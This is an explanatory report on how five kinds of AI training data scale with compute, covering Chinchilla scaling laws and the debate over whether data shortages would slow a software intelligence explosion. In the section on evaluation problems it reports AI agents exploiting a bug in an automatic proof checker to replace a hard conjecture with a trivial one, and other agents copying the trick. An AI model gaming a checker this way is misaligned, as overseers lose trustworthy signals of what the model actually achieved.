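# How Five Kinds of AI Training Data Grow, and Why Computing Power Speeds Up Only Some of Them

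## Five sources of training data and how scaling laws use them

Training data are the examples an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns from, such as books and web pages for a chatbot, recorded games for a chess program, or decades of weather measurements for a forecasting system. Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks, mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training uses the examples to set those numbers. Since about 2010, developers have made such systems more capable largely by using larger networks, more examples and more computing power.

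A company can get more computing power by building another data centre. It can then easily generate more chess games by having a computer play against itself, but it can't generate more records of real hurricanes. How far a shortage of data could hold back AI progress depends on how much of the missing data computers can generate.

### Tokens, parameters and compute

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns mainly by predicting text. It receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training program then adjusts the network slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. Developers call this phase pretraining. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the source of a model's grammar and broad knowledge of the world. A much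 smaller later phase, fine-tuning, adapts the model to particular tasks or teaches it to follow instructions.

Tokens are pieces of text, either words or fragments of words. Three English words make about four tokens, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates training compute, C, from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more. The total compute C for D tokens is therefore about 6ND operations.

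According to Our World in Data, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on an estimated 4 billion tokens in 2019 and GPT-4 on almost 13 trillion in 2023. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a corpus of 22 trillion tokens for four of its six openly published language models.

### Five kinds of data

Media data are text, images, audio and video that people make, including demonstrations they are paid to record. English Wikipedia, for example, had about 4.6 billion words in September 2024.

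Rule-based data come from a program that applies exact rules and can use them to check the result. When a chess program plays itself, the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, so no person needs to judge the game.

Simulated data come from a program that approximates some part of the real world, such as a driving simulator with virtual pedestrians. Unlike the rules of chess, the simulator can be wrong, for example in how it models a wet road.

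Experimental data record what happens when a person or machine acts on the real world. For example, a robot arm produces such data when it tries to lift a mug and logs whether the mug slipped.

Observational data record real events that the observer does not control, such as the path of a hurricane.

The five categories are a convenience, and some data fit more than one. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens in *K2-Horizon* are synthetic, meaning a model wrote them. This text derives from the human writing the model learned from, but its volume depends on compute. Programming exercises often combine software that people wrote with tests that run automatically. A person who steers a robot by remote control produces a demonstration and an experiment at the same time.

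### The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data and its compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and found that error fell smoothly as any one of these inputs grew, as long as the other two were not the limiting factor. With the data fixed, making the model larger brought diminishing returns. Even so, data looked like a minor input, because the best use of extra compute was mostly to train a bigger model. The amount of data would grow only as compute to the power 0.27, so ten times the compute would require less than twice the text.

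Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher.

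Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the two groups' disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, the plan for making adjustments smaller as training proceeds. Kaplan's group had used one schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than necessary. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) lists later explanations, including that the two groups counted different parameters. Its own tests support Chinchilla's advice on how to divide compute.

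The Chinchilla law has this form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average penalty per token, measured in nats. Each penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a perfect predictor scores zero. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The term A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for having finite data. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

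E is the loss that remains with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, the part of the next word that nobody could predict. *On AI Scaling*, a blog essay by Splitting Infinity, points out that E is a property of the data and could be zero where a program can check every answer exactly, as in chess, although progress would still slow down as mistakes became rare.

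The constants in the original paper were faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again to 240 of them. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made matters worse. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had 20. The new fit is:

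L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

As a check, for Chinchilla's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 operations, minimising L under the constraint C = 6ND gives about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to what Hoffmann's group used.

### What more compute buys when the data stay fixed

As an example, a model might have a trillion parameters and be trained on 15 trillion tokens. These sizes are realistic, as *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, later updated) gives the same figures for Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026. But Kimi uses only 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so its training took about a thirtieth of the compute needed for the example model, which uses every parameter for every token.

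The example needs 9 × 10^25 operations. It also sits almost exactly at the optimum for that budget, which the fitted law puts at 0.96 trillion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. Extra compute can now go entirely into a larger model, or into model and data in equal proportion:

| Compute | Data | Parameters (trillions) | Tokens (trillions) | Model penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
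| 1× | starting point | 1 | 15 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 1.881 |
| 10× | fixed | 10 | 15 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 1.863 |
| 10× | growing | 3.2 | 47 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 1.860 |
| 1,000× | fixed | 1,000 | 15 | 0.003 | 0.032 | 1.852 |
| 1,000× | growing | 32 | 474 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 1.836 |
| unlimited | fixed | unlimited | 15 | 0 | 0.032 | 1.849 |

At ten times the compute, the loss with fixed data differs by only 0.004 from the loss with growing data. At a thousand times, the avoidable part of the loss, everything above E, falls by 71 per cent when data grow along with the model but by only 46 per cent when they do not. With 15 trillion tokens, the loss cannot drop below 1.849, however large the model. A developer who could expand both data and model would get below 1.849 with about 52 times the original compute.

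The growing path needs 474 trillion tokens, and people may not have written that much usable text. Fortune (2024) reported that the research group Epoch AI projected companies would run out of public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers can train on the same text several times, which somewhat reduces how much distinct text they need, but the scaling law is based on training runs that used each text at most once.

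These losses are all similar. Between the first row and the best one, the typical probability that the model assigns to the right token rises from 15.2 to 15.9 per cent. But loss is a poor guide to skill. Our World in Data gives the example of three-digit addition, which small models failed at and models above a certain size did easily.

The table may be unreliable because it extrapolates far beyond the runs used to fit the law. Its starting point uses about 7,000 times the compute of the largest of those runs, and its thousandfold rows use about seven million times as much. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) refitted the law to Hoffmann's lower-compute runs and predicted runs with up to 50 times the compute. The predictions were visibly worse than the fit to the full set.

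A harder test comes from Delphi, a family of 88 training runs. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that a Chinchilla law fitted to the 81 runs that used less compute was off by an average of 0.149 nats on the other seven, which used up to 333 times as much. The whole avoidable loss at the start of the worked example is 0.064. The two figures come from different texts and compare only loosely, but an error of that size could hide every difference in the table. The Delphi team's own forecast was off by only 0.018, so more accurate forecasts are possible.

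Part of the trouble may be that the Chinchilla law adds separate penalties for model size and data, so the benefit of a larger model does not depend on how much data it sees. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found, in two large grids of training runs, that it does depend on the data, and that growing both together lowers the loss by more than the two separate gains would suggest. The paper raises the sum of the two penalties to a power k, which its fits put between 0.31 and 0.45 (k = 1 gives the Chinchilla law). This cut the error for the largest held-out runs from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent on one grid but barely helped on the other, and the interaction was weak in Hoffmann's original data. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports the same pattern, with extra parameters helping less when data are scarce. If this holds for frontier models, the table overstates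 how well a developer who has run out of data can do.

E is uncertain too. Its standard error in the refit is 0.03 nats, about the size of the entire data penalty in the example. This error cancels when one compares two rows, but it makes it hard to know how far a model is from the lowest possible loss. Videau and colleagues found that their formula and the Chinchilla formula could describe the same runs with quite different values of E, because no run was large enough for the loss to level off. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) adds that at very large budgets E is so much larger than the other terms that all ways of dividing the compute look equally good, and extrapolation is of little use to a developer. The table's exact values are therefore less reliable than its overall pattern, which is that a fixed stock of data leaves a penalty that a larger model cannot remove.

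### How much data one per cent of compute brings

This report compares the five kinds of data by their compute elasticity, the percentage by which usable data grow when compute grows by one per cent and nothing else changes. Economists call this kind of ratio an elasticity. In symbols it is d ln D / d ln C, where D is usable data and C is compute. If it has the constant value ε, then k times the compute yields k^ε times the data.

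"Usable" means that the model can still learn something from the new data, so a million copies of one chess game count as one game. "Nothing else changes" means that the date is also held fixed, so text that people will write next year anyway doesn't count as data produced by compute.

Because of this second condition, the elasticity can differ from the historical ratio of data growth to compute growth. Our World in Data finds that training compute has doubled about every six months since 2010, while the datasets of language models have tripled every year. Dividing the logarithms of the annual growth factors gives 0.79 per cent more data for each 1 per cent more compute. But companies mostly collected text that people had already written, so the extra compute did not produce it. Such a ratio can hold for a decade and then fall towards zero when the stock of existing text runs low.

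The Chinchilla law gives a benchmark for the elasticity. With the refitted constants, optimal training uses 0.49 per cent more data for every one per cent more compute. The newer fits by Videau and colleagues imply values between roughly 0.43 and 0.54, depending on the training runs, so a half is a reasonable approximation. (Kaplan's law gives only 0.27.) A kind of data therefore needs an elasticity of at least about a half to keep up with growing models. In practice the need may be greater. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers often train a small model on far more data than the optimum, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards.

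The initial values below for the five kinds of data are guesses based on how each kind arises, and measurement could prove any of them wrong.

| Kind of data | First value | Data from 1,000× compute | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media | near 0 | about the same | People make it at their own pace |
| Rule-based | near 1 | up to 1,000× | Each example costs only computation |
| Simulated | 0.5 to 1 | 32× to 1,000× | Runs are cheap, but more runs do not correct the simulator's errors |
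| Experimental | 0 to 0.2 | 1× to 4× | Compute can choose better experiments, but machines, materials and patients limit their number |
| Observational | near 0 | about the same | Storms and illnesses occur at their own rate |

The value for rule-based data is somewhat doubtful because it assumes that every example takes the same amount of compute to produce. This is true when a small fixed program writes the examples, but not when the growing model does. Each token then takes about 2N operations, and the best N grows roughly as the square root of compute. If the developer uses a constant share of compute to generate examples, the number of new tokens also grows only as the square root of compute. The elasticity therefore drops to one half, which is just enough to keep up with the demand for training data.

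### Shortages of quantity, quality and coverage

D in the scaling law is just the number of tokens, and a developer can have plenty of tokens and still lack the data it needs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of shortage, a division it credits to Herbie Bradley. A shortage of quantity means too little more of the same, such as further Wikipedia articles. A shortage of quality means the existing examples show the right skill but do so badly; step-by-step expert solutions to hard mathematics problems would help. A shortage of coverage means the skill is missing from the data altogether. Forethought's examples are operating machines in a factory and, less obviously, building financial models in Excel, where the data contain many finished spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built them.

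The worked example considers only the quantity of data. Better data would change the constants in the law, and therefore the best division of compute. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a study by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which higher-quality text favoured fewer tokens per parameter. The formula accounts for almost none of the effect of coverage, because researchers usually measure the loss on held-out text from the same mixture that they train on. A model can approach the floor on web text without any exposure to skills that the web does not record. Kaplan and colleagues did find that progress on one collection of text carried over to others, such as books and Wikipedia, with a roughly constant penalty, but all of those collections were English prose.

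Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* goes further and argues that each of the four big breakthroughs in language models came from opening up a new source of data. That is hard to prove, since each new source also needed a method that could use it. But if the claim is even partly right, looking at elasticity alone can mislead. Rule-based data may grow a thousandfold with compute, for example, but a thousand times as many chess games will still contain nothing about how to run a lathe.

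## The view that computing power can produce the data AI needs

A developer who runs short of data can use computers to generate more, or look for a training method that needs less. People who doubt that data will hold back AI for long expect both approaches to work, and they expect AI itself to do much of the work.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that AI agents, systems that act on their own towards a goal, will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from experience. Both are leading researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a reward for good results. They say the data must keep improving as the agent gets stronger, because any fixed procedure for generating it "will quickly become outstripped" (quoted in TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*). For example, a chess program that already beats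 weak opponents easily learns little from beating them again.

### Turning compute into data

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the case in more detail in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They ask how AI might get from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability of a median human on most cognitive tasks, to superintelligence, which would outperform large organisations of experts. One possible obstacle, the "data wall", is that models are growing faster than the world's supply of new text that could improve them.

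The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, by one estimate. If the optimal dataset size grows with the square root of compute, as the Chinchilla scaling law suggests, datasets have to double in size every year. The supply of human writing grows much more slowly, so most of the additional data would have to come from somewhere else.

Models can generate their own training data, but Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that when each model simply trains on text from the one before, performance levels off and can even get worse. They propose using compute to improve the output before training on it. For example, a model might write a hundred solutions to a problem, and a search procedure might pick out the best. Training on the chosen solutions makes the model more likely to find a good one at the first attempt, so the next round starts from a higher level.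 DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero improved in a similar way. With millions of people using a model every day, the same process could produce a great deal of data slightly better than the model's unaided output.

Simulation and interaction are the other sources. Where a good enough simulator exists, more compute produces more simulated data, and AI coding assistants can help write the simulators. The group's example is DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which trained on a very large set of computer-generated tasks with several agents in each. The worlds were simple, and the difficulty came from the other agents, whose behaviour grew more complex over time. This nearly meets Silver and Sutton's condition, since nobody has to design each harder level by hand.

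AI companies already use computing power to generate a lot of data. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports guesses that they use around 20 per cent of their compute for this.

*From AGI to ASI* concludes that if more compute and larger models drive progress, data generation may be able to grow at a similar pace, which would make data "a friction but not a fundamental blocker". According to its summary, however, it is unclear whether generated data can meet the demand.

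Two other obstacles on the group's list affect generated data. One, the "evaluation problem," is that selecting good output requires a reliable judge. In one case study, AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. A model trained on whatever this checker accepted would have learned to cheat. Checking is usually more reliable in mathematics than almost anywhere else, so the example is worrying for fields with weaker judges.

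The "abstraction barrier", the idea that models that learn from human concepts may be unable to form new ones, is more speculative. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could work out general relativity. If they are right, more data built from existing concepts would not be enough, and AI would have to test new ideas against the physical world, only as fast as experiments can be run.

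### A learner that needs less data

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, relies less on generated data than Genewein and colleagues, who hope to raise the number of tokens. He expects AI to discover learning methods that get more out of each token. Either approach would shrink the data penalty in the Chinchilla law. In the earlier example with 15 trillion tokens, if a new method let models learn as much from one token as they now learn from ten, the penalty would fall from 0.032 to 0.014 without any new text.

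Davidson expects progress in three phases. In the first, companies keep scaling up until AI systems match people at AI research. The second is a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period in which AI improves AI software faster and faster on roughly fixed hardware. In the third, AI learns thousands of specific jobs across the economy.

The explosion begins around the point where a company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Davidson guesses that together they would supply perhaps ten times the research labour of the humans alone, because the two have different strengths. That would make software progress about three times as fast and overall AI progress about twice as fast.

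On this view, AI research happens on computers, inside the companies that build AI. If a model is bad at some research task, its developer can watch it fail at the real job, then write tests and build a training environment (a set of tasks with automatic scoring) for the missing skill. The developer can do all this without access to a factory or a hospital.

The research also doesn't need a growing amount of data. Software progress, as Davidson uses the term, means reaching the same ability with less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse one dataset in every experiment. How much of the past progress came from better data is disputed. The amount of training data could not grow by orders of magnitude on fixed hardware, because training on more tokens would require a smaller model.

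The automated researchers then look for a learning method with much better sample efficiency, meaning it needs far fewer examples to reach a given skill. Davidson takes humans as proof that such methods are possible, because current language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. Such a method might come from improved training algorithms, models that keep learning while they work, synthetic data based on a few real examples, or an approach nobody has thought of yet.

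The next step in the argument is that such a method, though developed on digital tasks, would also work elsewhere. Davidson distinguishes trained networks, which transfer badly, from learning methods, which transfer well. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the method behind AlphaZero produced networks that mastered both games. The Transformer, the network design behind current language models, was developed for language but also works well for images, audio and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory.

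AI companies could also aim directly for methods that transfer to new tasks, which evolution never did. They could develop a method on coding and mathematics, try it on *World of Warcraft* and accounting software, and keep only what works there too. The final test would be a few physical tasks.

After the explosion, AI would need only about as many examples of a job as a human trainee does. Davidson thinks workers could record these examples within months if everyone cooperated, and expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within a year.

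Companies might refuse to share their data, since a rival could then buy an AI that knows their business. Davidson replies that AI developers could pay very high prices, or offer each company a model that nobody else can use. "The market economy will find a way," Davidson told Transformer. A footnote in the essay gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose three companies earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, the industry earns $5, but the holdout takes $4 of it because it is now the scarce resource. Every company therefore does better by being the last to sell, and the deal may never happen. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this case is.

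### How well learning methods transfer

AlphaZero and the Transformer are somewhat weak evidence that learning methods transfer in general, because they are famous partly for having transferred. A better test is to have a computer search for a learning method using one set of tasks, then try that method on other tasks.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, 2020) describes a program that found a learning rule using only toy environments. Agents that used this rule then learned to play complex Atari video games to a non-trivial level.

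Google DeepMind's DiscoRL system (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) did this on a much larger scale. People normally write the equations that determine how an agent changes after each experience. DiscoRL replaces these equations with a second neural network, the meta-network. The meta-network starts out random, so agents learn nothing useful from it at first. Many agents then train with it in different games, and the system adjusts it to improve their performance. When the search ends, the finished meta-network can train new agents in new games.

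A training rule found by a search on 57 Atari games also worked in two other collections of games with very different images and controls. It also trained agents with many more parameters than those in the search. The rules improved as the number and variety of games increased. They matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks.

These results support Davidson's claim that an automated search on digital tasks can find a learning method that transfers. However, all the tests were in games, and the new agents still needed a lot of practice. Each one got 200 million steps in the published Atari tests, according to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026). Davidson's argument depends on a method that both transfers and learns from few examples, and DiscoRL shows only that transfer is possible.

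*GREMLIN* is a small experiment that ran DiscoRL's search procedure on sixteen randomly generated environments instead of games designed by people. The resulting rule beat an untrained one in all 26 games tested. In four new games from the same generator, it closed 96 per cent of the gap between random play and DQN, a standard learning algorithm from 2015. But it scored below DQN in all six human-designed games. In LunarLander, where the player has to land a spacecraft, agents averaged −185 points with the untrained rule, 47 with GREMLIN's and 188 with DQN.

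Gaspard used less than a hundredth of the experience that went into DeepMind's 57-game rule, so a longer search might do better. Still, a learning rule found by training seems, like other trained networks, to work best on tasks similar to those it trained on. This makes Davidson's distinction less sharp than it sounds. One proposed route to sample efficiency, a model that learns while it works, is also a trained network, and Davidson calls it an in-between case in the footnotes.

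Human-designed methods don't always transfer easily either. According to *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, adjusting a reinforcement learning algorithm's settings to move it from video games to robotics takes substantial effort, expertise and compute. The paper presents Dreamer, a general algorithm meant to avoid this work. Automated researchers could make the adjustments, but every setting they try on a real robot takes up robot time.

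### Why Davidson expects only a delay

Davidson accepts that data shortages could significantly delay the first phase, before AI matches human researchers. There is plenty of code to learn from but much less data that demonstrates good research judgement, and models still transfer only a little of what they learn through reinforcement learning to tasks they haven't practised. Developers might have to record researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of the job. Davidson's estimate of a modest delay applies only to the explosion that follows.

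Two problems would slow the explosion itself. One is that human expertise roughly limits the quality of data that is easy to get. OpenAI reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Once AI is better than the bankers, it has to make better examples itself, by thinking for longer or setting itself harder tasks. Davidson expects this to work, because checking an answer is easier than finding one, but to be harder than copying experts. The effect is probably small if software progress has not slowed in areas where data are already close to the limit of human expertise.

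The other problem is what Davidson calls the paradigm tax. AI models understand the Transformer well because they have read millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. A technique that AI invented last week has no such literature. AI could write a paper about it, but current models learn too inefficiently to master an idea from a few papers. They would need a large and varied set of examples, which AI would need considerable resources to produce. An AI that matched people on existing techniques could therefore be worse than them at using techniques it had invented itself. The problem would fade as learning methods improved.

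Davidson would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. A footnote in the Forethought essay illustrates how it might still accelerate. Suppose that AI would otherwise need 4 months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. Data problems might stretch these steps to 6 months and 1.5 months. The total would rise from 5 months to 7.5, but the second step would still take only a quarter as long as the first.

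This works because both steps become longer by the same factor. If the factor grew from one step to the next, it could cancel the acceleration. In Davidson's example, the factor would have to quadruple to do that. But if each step would otherwise take 80 per cent as long as the one before, the factor would only have to grow by 25 per cent per step.

Davidson argues that the factor stays about the same because no step above the ceiling can draw on better human data. That seems right, but each step could still require more resources to make and check good data. Davidson also considers the possibility that data get gradually harder to improve as they approach the ceiling. Past trends would then already include that slowdown, and progress beyond the ceiling could speed up more than forecasts suggest.

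A bigger threat to the argument may be that some software improvements pay off only in larger training runs, with more parameters and more tokens. Davidson classifies this as a shortage of compute. Without growing compute, algorithmic progress might be half as fast, which Davidson says could very plausibly prevent the explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the need for compute-heavy experiments as one of the strongest objections to the idea.

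The usual test for a software intelligence explosion is whether doubling total research effort at least doubles software efficiency, because below that threshold progress slows down. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that compute limits cut the returns to research about threefold, to below the threshold. So even if Davidson is right about data, the explosion may not happen.

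The argument may also be circular. The explosion is supposed to produce a learner with human-level sample efficiency, but a reader of the Forethought essay suggests in a comment that it may need such a learner to start. Good research judgement requires learning from few examples, because the field keeps changing. Davidson discusses a similar objection in footnotes, suggesting that people would at first keep doing the parts of research with little data, and that without people AI could manage by checking constantly and thinking for a very long time. Working this way would seriously slow AI down, but its speed and numbers might make up for that.

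### What the argument depends on

For the case to hold, the evidence has to give favourable answers to most of these questions:

1. Can generated data keep improving in fields where no exact rule can check the results? The answer depends on how accurate simulators are and how easily a model can fool an automatic judge.
2. Can AI learn to do AI research from data that its developers already have or can quickly make?
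3. Can AI research speed up on fixed hardware before AI learns as efficiently as people do?
4. Can a learning method developed on digital tasks master physical ones from few real examples?
5. Does the extra cost of making better data stay roughly constant as AI improves?
6. How long does it take to collect the real-world data that even a very efficient learner would need?

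## The view that the world sets the pace of data gathering

Davidson expects a very efficient learner to pick up most jobs in competitive industries within about a year. Critics doubt that AI research inside a data centre can produce such a learner. They think most of what a capable system has to learn comes from trying things on customers, machines and living cells, none of which respond sooner when computers get faster.

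### Improving against tests alone

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, accepts in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that AI may soon automate AI research, but he doesn't expect superintelligence in other fields to follow quickly. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. A company whose AI improves itself in isolation can judge each new model only by the company's own tests. Reed thinks scores on those tests would keep rising without a matching gain in the models' ability to run a business or design a drone.

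Reed starts from the claim that models get good at what they practise, and cites their uneven skills as evidence. Some models outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but lose at noughts and crosses. Developers also seem to add skills one at a time. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single failure. Peter McIntyre, whose company also builds them, told Transformer that the work depends heavily on scarce human experts.

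Reed argues that AI companies lack suitable training data for most tasks. The internet is full of advice about negotiating or managing people, but it contains few records of anyone doing these things step by step. Reed compares training on such advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Code is an exception because the text is itself the finished work.

Better sample efficiency would not help where there are no relevant data, but most jobs provide some. New employees, like an AI, start without any record of how their particular firm works, and they manage with general skills, a few examples and some correction from colleagues. Davidson's efficient learner could do the same, though it would still need someone outside the data centre to correct it.

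Reed gives two reasons why simulation can't replace this contact with the world. One is that AI can't reliably grade work it doesn't yet understand. On SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. The other reason, which Reed calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Customers reveal what they want from a new product only when they choose whether to buy it, so the data don't exist before the product does. This seems right for markets and elections, but it is weaker for chemistry, where the answer doesn't depend on preferences.

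Reed argues that the designers of an AI that learned on the job would still need a varied set of real problems to tell which way of learning works best, even if the AI itself did not need the data in advance. The game experiments with DiscoRL and GREMLIN partly support this, because how well a learning rule transferred depended on the games used to find it.

Some evidence suggests that tests overstate real ability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that models can complete 80 per cent of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as the figure for real work inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark estimates were converted from a general index of ability, so the exact ratios may not mean much. OpenAI's real-work figure grew between June and October 2026, though far more slowly than the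 forecasts implied. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes an older example, a tool for predicting sepsis that was accurate in internal validation but far less accurate in hospitals.

In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson discusses AI that excels in the lab but not in the real world, and doesn't think this weakness would stop an intelligence explosion. Davidson and Reed could both be partly right, because a software intelligence explosion needs AI that is good at AI research, and Reed's essay is mainly about tasks other than AI research.

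Davidson and Reed disagree more directly about how long it would take to collect the missing data. Davidson thinks workers could record what they do within months. Reed gave Transformer the example of the chipmaker TSMC. Reed suspects that even if every employee wore a camera and explained each step, the first recordings would take months and wouldn't work well enough, so the company would have to learn how to use them and try again. Such delays could add several years. Neither estimate is based on an actual attempt, and the answer depends mostly on how many rounds of recording would be needed.

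### Why data from the real world cost more

Alex Irpan, who has worked on robot learning, gives a more practical reason why data gathering is slow. Engineers have spent decades making computers predictable, so a program can make any number of exact copies of a file. Irpan points out that a robot's program, by contrast, acts on a changing world that it senses imperfectly. When a robot suddenly performs worse, the cause may be the model or the surroundings, or the team may have read too much into a few trials.

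Irpan expects language models to run into the same problems as they do more in the world. One observation can change the conditions for the next, as happened when Microsoft's Bing chatbot insisted that the film *Avatar 2* had not come out yet, although it was already in cinemas. People who later tried to reproduce the mistake couldn't, because the chatbot found news articles about it and corrected itself.

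Gaps can remain even where a computer can generate data without limit. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, learned from an enormous number of games against itself. Researchers then trained a second program to find its weaknesses. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the second program's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without computer help. KataGo's games against itself had evidently not prepared it for this attack. Irpan thinks a very pessimistic conclusion would be unfair, since robustness was not a main goal for KataGo's developers.

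Data from the real world also go out of date. Nathan Lambert, a language-model researcher, argues in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that real systems drift and wear out. Some new data therefore only keep a model from getting worse. Lambert expects reinforcement learning in such settings to progress like robotics, which has been a "slow grind".

Richard Sutton, whose work with Silver supports the more optimistic view, shares the critics' doubts about simulators. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They believe the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it has learned. Sutton expects experience to produce superhuman AI, but that experience would have to come largely from the world.

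Irpan thinks people can overcome these difficulties with hard work. For instance, makers of self-driving cars were collecting data on rare road events long before language-model developers worried about coverage. The argument is about the cost of each useful record and sets no upper limit on how many records people can collect.

### How waiting time limits a research cycle

Lambert expects AI to become central to AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes three kinds of friction. The first is that automated research works best when optimizing a single number, such as a model's loss, while good researchers have to balance many goals. In an earlier project, Lambert's team found that a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples also improved mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find that nobody could have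 made by steadily improving one score.

Company politics is another source of friction, since people decide which projects get the computers. The last source is that each additional AI agent helps less. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some can direct 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design about how much faster a whole program runs when only part of it is sped up.

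The same rule applies to experiments. Suppose AI speeds up a share p of a research cycle by a factor s. The remaining share, 1 − p, is waiting time, which the outside world sets. The new cycle takes (1 − p) + p/s of the original time, so the speed-up is:

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

For example, a ten-day cycle might consist of eight days of thinking and two days of waiting for a result, so p is 0.8. If AI thinks ten times as fast, the cycle takes 2.8 days, a speed-up of 3.6. At a hundred times the speed, it still takes 2.08 days. Even infinitely fast thinking leaves the two days of waiting, so research can never go more than five times as fast.

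| Thinking | Waiting | Speed-up with 10× faster thinking | With 100× | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Lambert's *State of play* essay criticises *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research eventually becomes 100 times as fast, even counting the time experiments take. If the series of experiments is fixed, that speed-up requires waiting to take up less than one per cent of the cycle today.

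People's thinking can also be the slow part. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, expects the design and testing of experiments to become ten times as fast in the near future, but not the work of forming hypotheses and building intuition. If each takes up half of research time today, research as a whole would go only 1.8 times as fast.

One reader replied to Lambert on Interconnects that the AI researchers in *AI 2027* would do this slow part too, since the scenario assumes they are better than people at the whole job. The reader suggested that companies could train models to have good research ideas, by rewarding ideas that improve performance in small experiments, and to predict the results of training runs. If this works, the remaining limit is the time experiments take. In AI research these are mostly training runs, which faster chips and better software can shorten, while biology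 experiments can require waiting for cells to grow, which is harder to avoid.

### Slow data and data that nobody can gather in parallel

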